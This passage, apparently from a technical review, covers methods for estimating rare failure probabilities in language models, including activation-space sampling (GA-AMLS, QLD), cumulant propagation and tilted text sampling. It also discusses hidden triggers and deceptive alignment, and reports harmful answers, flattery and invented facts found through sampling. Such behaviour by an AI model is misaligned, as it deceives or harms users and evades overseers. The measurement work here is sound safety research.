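| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The search methods did best, with MHIS ahead in the larger models. Wu and Hilton attribute MHIS's lead to interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores and which probably matter more in larger models. Even the best scores are poor, since a method that overestimated every probability 11-fold would have a loss of 1.48. The results also vary greatly between distributions. In the 4-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 on icl, where ITGIS barely beat the constant guess, but ITGIS did better than MHIS on Spanish text.

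Wu and Hilton compute these scores after transforming each estimate x into axᶜ + b, because the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. They choose the constants to minimise the loss for each method, model and distribution, and b replaces every zero with a reasonable small number. To prevent overfitting, they score each token with constants fitted to the others, but the fit still requires reference probabilities for similar tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have these probabilities in deployment.

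Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally. They also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which improved its results. The ranking then reversed, with average losses for the 4-layer model of 47 for QLD, 380 for MHIS and 707 for ITGIS. A tenfold error adds about 3 to this loss, while an estimate of zero for a token with p = 10⁻⁷ adds about 330, so the zeros explain most of the difference. The penalty for a zero is a choice, and a smaller penalty would narrow the gap.

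QLD also scores poorly. Its loss of 47 would result if every token's estimate were off by a factor of about 650, though fewer, much larger errors could produce the same average. Its estimates were mostly too high, particularly for the rarest tokens. However, it is fast because it uses the same activations for all target tokens, whereas the search methods need a new run for each.

Which method is better depends on whether reference probabilities are available to correct the zeros. Parulekar and Liu's own estimator runs MALA on the activations.

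### Training a model to lower the estimate

Wu and Hilton also propose reducing the probability of a bad output by training the model to lower an estimate of that probability. They argue that this generalises adversarial training, the standard method of searching for inputs that cause bad outputs and training the model on them.

The argument holds for importance sampling. The estimate is an average of weights over the triggering texts, so lowering it means changing the model's behaviour on those texts. Whether t is the model's most likely next token is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, so training would use something smoother, such as the probability that the model gives to t. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this method weights each trigger by μ(x)/g(x), which gives common triggers more influence than rare ones. If the search finds no triggers, neither method has anything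 to train on.

QLD could still provide a training signal in that case, which is why ARC values such methods despite their lower accuracy. ARC's *Low probability estimation in language models* describes the approach as a possible remedy for worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it appears to be in training. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. But QLD might miss this too. If none of the sampled texts suggests that it is 2032, the recorded activations may contain no trace of the bad behaviour, and recombining them can't add it.

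Training on an estimate can also make the estimate less accurate. Suppose that a and b are independent, that each is large with probability 10⁻³, and that the model outputs t when both are large. The true probability and the QLD estimate are both 10⁻⁶. Training might then produce a model in which a is large in only one text in 10,000 and b is extreme in exactly those texts, positive in half of them and negative in the other half. The two parts remain uncorrelated, and the estimate falls to 10⁻⁴ × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁹, while the true probability rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵. This example is contrived, but the method does not rule it out, and Wu and Hilton did not train a model on any of their estimates.

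Even an accurate reduction in p protects only against limited changes in the inputs. If no text is more than 1,000 times as common in deployment as under μ, the failure rate in deployment is at most 1,000p. An attacker who chooses the text is not limited in this way. A text of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/1000, has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ under μ, so even if p were lowered to 10⁻¹², 10⁴⁸ such texts could still trigger the output.

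The benchmark is also very different from the failures that cause concern. A developer could block a single forbidden token, but harmful behaviour usually involves many tokens or a series of actions, and estimating the probability of whole responses requires other methods.

### Estimates without samples

QLD still uses samples, but it replaces the search for triggers with an assumption of independence. Another ARC project, which also includes Hilton but has a different Wu, avoids both the search and the sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each unit. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network with random weights over standard Gaussian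 inputs.

Their method, cumulant propagation, computes an approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

Applying ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to two independent standard Gaussian inputs gives two outputs, each with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A unit in the next layer that multiplies these outputs by 0.5 and −0.3 and adds the products has mean 0.2 × 0.399 = 0.080 and variance (0.25 + 0.09) × 0.341 = 0.116. If the unit were Gaussian, it would exceed 1.5 with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The true probability is about 9 × 10⁻⁴, some 60 times higher. Using only means and variances can therefore give badly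 wrong tail probabilities. Higher cumulants help to correct this error. Wider layers also reduce it, because a sum of many nearly independent terms is closer to Gaussian.

Wu and colleagues track cumulants up to an order K. They prove that the method can reach a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width, for networks of fixed depth whose unit functions are polynomials. Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², so the method's advantage grows with the width. The result requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², and it holds on average over random weights, so the method can do worse on individual networks.

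The method loses its advantage over sampling in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. In their tests at width 256 with ReLU units, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate for four, using the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, they were less accurate than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count only arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

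To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a unit in the fourth hidden layer exceeds 3 in 205 random networks. With K = 3, the method took about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, its relative error was below 30%, while naive sampling with the same computation has a relative error of about 1,000%. The method outperformed all the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly 10⁻⁸.

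These results depend on the weights being random. In a wide random network, the covariance between two units is typically of order 1/√n, so the terms the method omits are small. Training changes the weights together to produce particular behaviour, and many units may then respond jointly to one pattern in the input. A hidden trigger would work this way, and an approximation that discards most joint effects could miss it.

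Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer apply once training has begun. They suggest treating trained weights as a learned structure plus a random remainder, and expect that finding the structure will require access to the training process. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, and they leave open how to handle inputs available only as examples, as real text usually is.

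## Langevin sampling among a language model's activations

Parulekar and Liu propose an estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), that needs only example texts, whereas cumulant propagation requires a formula for the input distribution. They test it on the benchmark of Wu and Hilton, where F is the event that a chosen token t gets the highest logit. GA-AMLS runs the model on 65,536 random texts, fits a distribution to the activations from which the model computes its logits, and uses splitting with MALA moves to estimate the probability of F under the fitted distribution.

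Splitting has to move each surviving particle a little without losing the progress it has made. Text is unsuited to this because nothing lies halfway between two tokens, and replacing a single token can change the logits abruptly. The activations are 512 real numbers, which a sampler can change by any amount. Testing them also takes less compute, because computing the logits from them requires only the last step of the model, while methods that search for texts have to run every layer for each new text.

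### Whitening and the score

GA-AMLS records the activations v just before LayerNorm, an operation that rescales them to a standard mean and spread. Any vector is permissible at that point, whereas the vectors after LayerNorm all lie on a curved surface that almost any Langevin step would leave.

A few of the 512 activations vary far more than the rest, which slows the sampler. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1. The steps must be small enough for the second, so a random walk needs about 10,000 steps to cross the range of the first. GA-AMLS therefore whitens the activations as quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) does. The sampler moves the whitened activations u and converts them back to v = Au + m whenever it needs the logits, where m and A are the mean and matrix from the whitening.

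The score is the target token's lead over its strongest rival:

s(u) = z_t(u) − max zᵢ(u), with the maximum over all tokens i other than t.

It is negative for nearly all real texts, and t becomes the next token when it reaches 0.

### The fitted distribution

For the fitted distribution, μ̂, Parulekar and Liu make the whitened coordinates independent and give each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its density is proportional to (1 + u²/5)⁻³, so μ̂ is a Gibbs distribution at β = 1 with the energy

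U(u) = sum over the 512 coordinates of 3 ln(1 + uⱼ²/5).

The energy uses a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution because language models are known to have extreme activations. With a Gaussian, each term of the energy would be uⱼ²/2, which is 12.5 at uⱼ = 5, compared with 5.4 for the Student-t. A coordinate exceeds 5 with probability 2.1 × 10⁻³ under the Student-t distribution, about 7,000 times the probability under a standard Gaussian.

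Only m and A come from the recorded activations. Parulekar and Liu chose the shape of the tail by tuning on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which naive sampling can measure with modest compute. In these tests, Gaussian versions had a median loss 5.12 times that of matching Student-t versions. The tuning doesn't require knowing the probabilities of very rare tokens, but it assumes that a tail that works for one-in-ten-thousand events also works for one-in-a-billion events.

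### Thresholds steer and the drift holds back

GA-AMLS uses the same splitting scheme as for noisy images, starting 2,000 particles at recorded activations. At each level it keeps the 40% of particles with the highest scores, refills the population with copies of them, and runs 900 MALA steps on every particle. It rejects any proposal whose score is below the threshold and applies the Metropolis test for μ̂ to the rest.

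In each coordinate, the MALA proposal is

u_new = u − 6hu/(5 + u²) + √(2h) ξ.

The middle term, the drift, is the downhill gradient of U and doesn't depend on the score, so it pulls particles back towards typical activations, usually away from F. In an example with two coordinates, the score is 2u₁ + u₂ − 8, the threshold is −4 and the step size h is 0.1. The drift alone would take a particle from (2, 1), where the score is −3, to (1.87, 0.90), where it is −3.37. Noise values of 0.5 and −0.2 bring the proposal to (2.09, 0.81). The score there is −3.01, which is above the threshold, so the particle moves. Noise values of −1.2 and 0.3 would give a score of −4.31, which is below the threshold, so the particle would stay at (2, 1).

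GA-AMLS makes progress towards F only by raising the threshold and copying the particles above it. By contrast, the proposals in the tempered method of Tit and colleagues include a push along the gradient of the failure score. The Metropolis test would permit such a push in GA-AMLS too, but none of the three kinds of move that Parulekar and Liu compared includes one.

The drift is still useful because it allows larger steps. In 512 dimensions, a purely random step almost always makes u longer and so less probable, and the Metropolis test rejects it unless the step is very small. The drift offsets this lengthening. In the tuning tests, the best random-walk version had a median loss 2.10 times that of the best MALA version, even though it could make twice as many proposals per level (1,500 versus 750).

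During the first 126 steps at each level, the program adjusts the step size by the rule

h → h × exp(0.1 × (r − 0.57)),

where r is the fraction of proposals accepted. If 67% are accepted, h grows by 1%. After that h stays fixed, because continued adjustment could distort the distribution that the Metropolis test preserves. The target of 0.57 is the theoretical optimum for MALA in high dimension, but the theory assumes a smooth density, and the threshold here adds a hard edge.

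### Computation

When 40% of the particles survive each level, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes 23 levels and 41 million proposals. For the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu report a median of 408 seconds per target token, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD and one to two minutes for the searches.

One such estimate takes about as much arithmetic as running the two-layer model on eight million texts, judging by the paper's operation counts. Naive sampling with that many texts would find a token of probability 10⁻⁵ about 80 times, and the same texts could be used to estimate the probability of every other token. For all 256 target tokens of one text distribution, GA-AMLS needs roughly half the arithmetic of the 4.3-billion-text run that produced the reference probabilities. It therefore saves little when an analyst wants the probabilities of many tokens from a small model. The saving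 is larger for a single very rare token or a deeper model, since adding layers increases the arithmetic for each naive sample but hardly changes it for a MALA step.

### The cost of estimating too high or too low

Whether GA-AMLS is better than QLD depends on how much an underestimate should cost relative to an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu introduce the shifted-power Bregman loss to make this choice explicit. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

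p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

The integral adds up the distance from the true value p between p and p̂, and the factor (t + ε)^(−α) weights errors near zero more heavily, especially when α is large. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when an estimate is exactly zero. The factor in front of the integral gives the same relative error nearly the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵.

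Suppose p is 10⁻⁷, one estimate is 10⁻⁶ and another is 10⁻⁸. Without ε, which hardly matters for errors of this size, the losses are:

| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |

At α = 1.5 the loss is the same for both errors. At α = 2 the loss without ε is the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used, and it is almost five times as large for the low estimate as for the high one. The difference grows with the size of the error, so an estimate 500 times too high has about the same loss as one 8.3 times too low.

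When p is uncertain, the symmetric setting, α = 1.5, lowers the best report below the average. If p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the report that minimizes expected loss at α = 2 is the average, 5.05 × 10⁻⁷. At α = 1.5, it is 10⁻⁷, because the factor p^(α−2) gives more weight to the smaller p. The expected number of failures depends on the average, so someone planning for failures would want the larger number.

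### GA-AMLS against quadratic logit decomposition

The table gives losses averaged over the benchmark's eight text distributions.

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,550 |

With symmetric costs, GA-AMLS had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and text distribution, but at α = 2 QLD did in all 24. The near tie for the two-layer model comes from the hexadecimal texts, where GA-AMLS scored 273 and QLD scored 66. Over the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averaged 19 and QLD averaged 52.

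The order reverses because QLD mostly overestimates, while GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the true values but include some severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that QLD may therefore be preferable for a cautious audit of catastrophic risks. However, its overestimation is an unintended result of its independence assumption. An analyst worried about underestimates could instead multiply any estimate by a safety factor of known size.

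The results also depend on how rare a token is. The next table uses α = 1.5 and groups tokens by how often they appeared in the reference run. Its last column, calculated from the formula, gives the loss for returning zero for every token in the group.

| Times seen | QLD, 2 layers | GA-AMLS, 2 layers | QLD, 4 layers | GA-AMLS, 4 layers | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–19 | 108 | 18 | 95 | 19 | 33–69 |
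| 20–49 | 76 | 17 | 72 | 16 | 69–111 |
| 50–199 | 51 | 21 | 45 | 12 | 111–227 |
| 200–1,999 | 36 | 28 | 33 | 20 | 227–725 |
| 2,000 or more | 15 | 89 | 10 | 31 | 725–3,400 |

GA-AMLS does better for rare tokens and worse for the most common ones. A few near-zero estimates would be enough to explain the worse results, because each can add thousands to the loss when the token is common. In the rarest group, GA-AMLS beats both QLD and always returning zero. Always returning zero would also beat QLD there, so the loss isn't really symmetric for very large errors in that group.

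The reference probabilities are also least reliable in that group. Their relative standard error is 48% for a probability of 10⁻⁹, 15% for 10⁻⁸ and 5% for 10⁻⁷. This noise is small compared with the errors of either estimator, and GA-AMLS still outperforms the other estimator among tokens seen 50 to 199 times, where the noise is at most 14%.

Repeating the estimate does little to reveal its error. Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on each of 264 targets. Repeated runs of GA-AMLS typically agreed to within about 25%, but the errors had a standard deviation across tokens of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of 5 to more than 1,000.

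### A tail that the data cannot determine

Underestimates of this kind could come from poor mixing or from a fitted distribution that gives F too little mass. Parulekar and Liu attribute them to the fitted distribution. Acceptance rates stayed near 0.57 even in runs with severe underestimates, and in the runs they display, the particles' scores became nearly uncorrelated with earlier values within about 9 to 13 of the 900 available steps. The particles could still have moved slowly in directions that hardly affect the score.

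Changing the tail gives more direct evidence. With 12 hexadecimal target tokens and the two-layer model, they counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Fitted distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Gaussian | 11 of 12 |

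The tail made little difference on two other text distributions. Heavier tails tend to raise the estimates, and the count includes only underestimates, so it cannot show when a tail is too heavy.

The Student-t distribution is also wider overall than the Gaussian, as well as heavier-tailed, and some of its advantage may come from that width. In the published pseudocode, each Student-t coordinate has a scale of 1 and therefore a variance of 5/3, while the whitened activations have a variance of 1. In 512 dimensions, a typical draw from μ̂ has a length of about 29, compared with a root-mean-square length of 22.6 for the recorded activations.

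Assuming that the coordinates are independent is another weak point, as it is for QLD. Whitening also does not fix the axes, because rotating whitened coordinates gives another valid set. The choice of axes matters for independent Student-t coordinates, though not for a Gaussian. If token t wins when u goes beyond 5 along some direction, its probability is 2.1 × 10⁻³ when that direction is one of the axes, and about 6 × 10⁻⁵, some 35 times lower, when the direction is spread evenly over all 512 axes. A version in which all the coordinates share one heavy tail does not depend on the choice of axes. It removed the single severe hexadecimal underestimate that occurred with five degrees of freedom, but one token is very little evidence.

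More recorded activations would improve m and A, but estimates of the tail would still depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. A sample of 65,536 texts contains almost no information about combinations of activations that occur once in a billion texts.

### Activations without a text

A continuous distribution such as μ̂ also covers activations that no text produces. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, different texts almost surely give different final activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) points out that the activations that texts produce form a countable set, and proves that shifting one of them by a random vector almost surely takes it out of this set. GA-AMLS starts its particles at activations in this set, but its random moves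 then take them out of it in the same way.

This doesn't by itself make the estimate wrong. People often approximate discrete quantities with continuous distributions, and what matters is whether μ̂ gives F about the same mass as the texts do. A Gaussian fitted to the number of heads in 20 coin flips, with the usual half-unit adjustment, shows where such an approximation fails:

| Event | True probability | Gaussian approximation |
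|---|---|---|
| At least 13 heads | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| 20 heads | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| More than 20 heads | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The approximation is very accurate for common events, but its estimate is 11 times too high for the rarest event that can occur, and it gives an impossible event a positive probability. GA-AMLS could likewise give a positive probability to a token that no text in the distribution can trigger. The benchmark would not reveal this error because it uses only tokens that appeared in the reference run.

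One could check the activations found in F by turning them back into text. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers text by trying tokens at the first position until the activation matches, then moving to the next position. It needs the activations at all positions, but GA-AMLS samples only those at the last. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, though Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also assumes access to every position.

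An activation in a hole has no matching text, so the check would have to look for a text whose activation is nearby and also in F. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close such artificial activations come to real ones. Parulekar and Liu reduce the problem by fitting μ̂ to real activations, but they call the gap a fundamental limitation of activation-space methods, including QLD. The gap also means that GA-AMLS supplies no failing text that a developer could examine or use for training.

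### Diagnosis without certification

All the evidence comes from models with one, two or four layers, tested on random token sequences with a single output token. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether the balance of errors or the Student-t distribution would hold in modern models. They describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence to use alongside tests on real inputs, not as certified bounds. A certificate would need a limit on how far μ̂(F) can fall below μ(F), and neither the fit nor the sampler provides one.

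## Rare behaviour in whole completions

Most chat systems choose each token partly at random, so a model can answer the same question safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. To estimate how often this happens, an analyst fixes the prompt and treats each possible completion, the whole text the model writes in reply, as a point x. Its probability μ(x) is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the successive tokens of x. The distribution μ is a Gibbs distribution with energy −log μ(x), β = 1 and a partition function of 1. The failure region F contains every completion with the unwanted behaviour.

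Each answer the model gives is a sample from μ, so the analyst doesn't need a fitted distribution like the one GA-AMLS uses for activations. But whether a completion belongs to F now depends on all of its text, and often only a person or another model can check this.

### A tilted distribution over texts

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. They asked how often it writes something very hard to read. Each completion adds 100 tokens to the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. The score φ(x) is the automated readability index (ARI), which estimates the age a reader needs to be:

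ARI = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

A score of 1 corresponds to ages five to six and a score of 14 to a university student. A two-sentence text with 20 words and 80 characters scores 2.4. In a second experiment, the score was the log-probability of the completion.

To reach high scores, Dorman and colleagues sample from a tilted distribution, like the one that Wu and Hilton used for inputs:

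μ_s(x) = exp(sφ(x)) μ(x) / Z(s).

Here s is a constant called the tilt, and Z(s) is the average of exp(sφ(x)) under μ. The energy is −log μ(x) − sφ(x). At s = 0, the distribution is μ, the model's own. At s = 1, the probability of a text with a score of 12, relative to that of a text with a score of 2, is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times what it is under μ. A negative tilt favours low scores.

### Regenerating the end of a text

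The sampler comes from chemistry, where it is called transition path sampling. Each step changes the current completion as follows:

1. Pick a random position and delete everything after it.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new text with probability min{1, exp(s(φ_new − φ_old))}. Otherwise keep the old text and count it again.

Step 3 is the Metropolis test. The model proposes each ending with the probability that μ gives it, so μ cancels and acceptance depends only on the scores. With s = 0.5, the test accepts a new ending that lowers the score from 6 to 4 with 37% probability, and always accepts one that raises it. The sampler needs only the model's completions, not its weights or token probabilities.

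Text is discrete, so these are not Langevin moves. In place of the gradient, the model's own writing keeps the proposals plausible, and the acceptance test selects those with better scores. Neither directs the proposals towards high scores, so the chain finds them by trial and error. Wu and Hilton's search over prompts was also discrete, but it used gradients to choose which tokens to try.

At a strong tilt, the beginning of the text hardly ever changes. Only a tenth of the proposals cut the text within the first ten of its 100 tokens, and these produce an almost entirely new story. If the current text scores 14, a new one scores 3 and s = 1, the new text is accepted with probability e⁻¹¹, or about one in 60,000. Dorman and colleagues therefore increase the tilt in ten stages and start each stage from the last text of the previous one. Chains with a strong tilt towards high ARI still often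 got stuck in repetitive text. Dorman and colleagues suggest letting chains at different tilts exchange texts, which might help the stuck chains move on.

### Joining two runs into one probability

A tilted run produces high scores too often, by a factor that depends on the unknown Z(s). Chemists solve the same problem with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which Shirts and Chodera (2008) introduced in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*. *Reweighting from the mixture distribution* (Shirts, 2017) gives the simplest derivation, which pools all the runs and treats the pool as an importance sample from their mixture.

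Suppose that completions can score 0, 1, 2 or 3, and that the last three scores have probabilities of 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. The analyst doesn't know these values. A tilt of s = ln 100 multiplies the probability by 100 for each point of score, which makes the four scores about equally common. The analyst draws 1,000 texts from the model and 1,000 from the tilted distribution. A text from the pool then has the density

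g(x) = ½ μ(x) + ½ μ(x) 100^φ(x) / Z,

and its importance weight is

w(x) = μ(x)/g(x) = 2Z / (Z + 100^φ(x)).

Again μ cancels, leaving Z as the only unknown. The average weight over the pool estimates the total probability of all texts, which is 1. Setting the average to 1 and solving for Z gives 4.09 for the counts below, while the true value is 3.99.

| Score | Texts in model run | Texts in tilted run | Weight | Estimated probability |
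|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 991 | 240 | 1.61 | 0.989 |
| 1 | 9 | 262 | 0.0786 | 0.0107 |
| 2 | 0 | 251 | 8.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 0 | 247 | 8.18 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each estimate is the number of texts with that score across both runs, times the weight, divided by 2,000. All four are close to the true values. If all 2,000 texts had come from the model directly, the chance of seeing at least one with a score of 3 would have been 0.2%.

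The method works here because both runs contain texts with scores of 0 and 1, and this overlap determines Z. If the tilt instead multiplied the probability by a million per point, all 1,000 texts in the tilted run would probably score 3, while the model run might have 990 texts that score 0 and ten that score 1. The equation would still have a solution, but the resulting probability of a score of 3 would be 10⁻⁷, which is ten times too low.

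Intermediate tilts fill such gaps. With several runs, each has its own tilt s_k, partition function Z_k and number of samples N_k, out of N in total. The weight becomes

w(x) = 1 / (sum over k of (N_k/N) exp(s_kφ(x))/Z_k),

and each Z_k must equal the pool's average of w(x) exp(s_kφ(x)). A computer solves these equations together, with Z fixed at 1 for the run without a tilt. Dorman and colleagues print the shares as 1/N_k, apparently by mistake. In *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations* (2022), each run counts in proportion to its number of samples, as in the formula above. The mistake probably didn't affect their results, because they used a standard software package.

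### How far the story model's curve can be trusted

Dorman and colleagues compared this method with naive sampling using about the same number of generated tokens, a little over 400 million per score. Naive sampling produced 4.2 million completions, so the smallest nonzero probability it could estimate was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The tilted runs produced about eight million completions, averaging 50 new tokens each, and the researchers added 200,000 ordinary completions to these. The curves from the combined set reach densities orders of magnitude lower than naive sampling could, though the smallest values are plotted and not listed.

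Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each run and checked convergence with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the differences between chains with the variation inside each chain. It is close to 1 when the chains agree, and they dropped every tilt where it reached 1.1. They also required an overlap of at least 0.03 between neighbouring tilts, measured as the probability that a text from one run belongs to the other. They computed 96% confidence intervals by resampling whole chains 100 times. When they repeated the analysis with only the first half of each run, most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly their full size. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

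Most of these checks compare the chains with one another, so they can't detect a kind of text that every chain has missed. Similarly, splitting runs can agree closely even when they have all lost a failure region.

Many of the sampled texts with extreme scores were repetitive rather than difficult, such as one with a character called "Trurururu" whose name goes on for dozens of syllables. Adding one nonsense word of 70 letters to the 20 simple words above raises the ARI from 2.4 to 17.5, above Dorman and colleagues' cap of 15. The model assigned quite high probabilities to many of these texts. Much of the high-score tail therefore reflects how often the model gets stuck repeating itself, which the index was not designed to detect. Dorman and colleagues suggest that counting repeated tokens could catch such completions early.

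### Behaviours with no halfway stage

The tilt only helps if the score rises gradually. If the score is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for all others, the tilt treats all harmless texts equally, and the chain can reach its first harmful answer only by chance. Dorman and colleagues recommend using a smoother score in these cases, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the method of Dorman and colleagues found no instances of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the method's local changes, which seldom reach isolated groups of texts. An independent test would be useful because they were promoting a competing method, but the frozen beginnings described above make their explanation plausible.

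Their own method is importance sampling from a modified version of the model. They tested it on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small (120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (2.6 billion parameters). The reference probabilities, which were obtained independently, were as low as 10⁻⁹. For the simplest events, in which the text contains a particular token, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as naive sampling at probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, counting the computation needed to prepare the modified model. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 powers of ten, or a factor of 16.

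Splitting also works on text, because a model writes one token at a time. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model at intervals and sort the unfinished answers into groups, using the model's internal activations as a sign of where each answer is heading. They then copy some answers and drop others so that every group has the same number, while keeping each group's total weight unchanged.

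Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have weight 0.01, and two of them look likely to turn harmful. After regrouping, 50 copies of those two have weight 0.0004 each, and 50 ordinary answers have weight 0.0196 each. If three of the copies end in F and none of the ordinary answers do, the estimate is 0.0012. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped. Poor grouping makes it noisier, though, because a harmful answer left among the ordinary ones adds 49 times as much to the estimate as a harmful copy.

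### Sampling from a less safe variant

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied harmful answers from larger models. They first measured how often a single answer per request misses harmful behaviour. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and a judge model scored the answers. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer. The first column uses one answer per request, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, and the second uses 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request.

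| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, they use importance sampling and draw from g, a less safe variant of the same model. Both versions can compute the probability of any answer, so the weight μ(x)/g(x) is known exactly and there is no normalizing constant Z to estimate. The judge decides which answers count as failures.

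Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matches naive estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability around 10⁻⁴. A naive sample of 500 answers would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmless questions that might lead to flattery or invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

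The variance depends on how far the variant departs from the original. A weight is a product of ratios, one for each token, so small differences accumulate. If the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean square of the weights over 200 tokens is about 7 times the square of their mean. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it is about 66 million times. A stronger variant gives harmful answers more often, but its weights are also more uneven. For each model, Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to estimate which setting would work best, and chose that one. In tests with 500 samples, the chosen setting had the lowest mean squared error of the settings compared, and this was true for every model.

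This error is relative to a naive estimate from 10,000 answers, which is rough. If ten of them are harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the naive estimate was zero. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ stays in the comparison only 10% of the time, and its naive estimate is then at least ten times too high. The comparison is therefore no check on probabilities much below 10⁻⁴.

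Some of the published estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. At that probability, the original model would almost never have written any of the harmful answers that the variant produced. But the original may have its own ways of giving a harmful answer, which the variant seldom uses, and the estimate would then miss them.

### From one request to many

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For the request with the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹², the most harmful rewording had an estimated probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but the effect also appeared in naive sampling. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request 100 times, it gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the most harmful rewordings.

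The risk in deployment therefore depends on the whole range of requests. If the model receives n independent requests, the chance that at least one has a failure probability above τ is 1 − Cⁿ, where C is the share of requests at or below τ. Angell and colleagues estimated C from 30% of the rewordings and predicted the risk for the other 70% well, but this was an easy test because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every original request in both parts.

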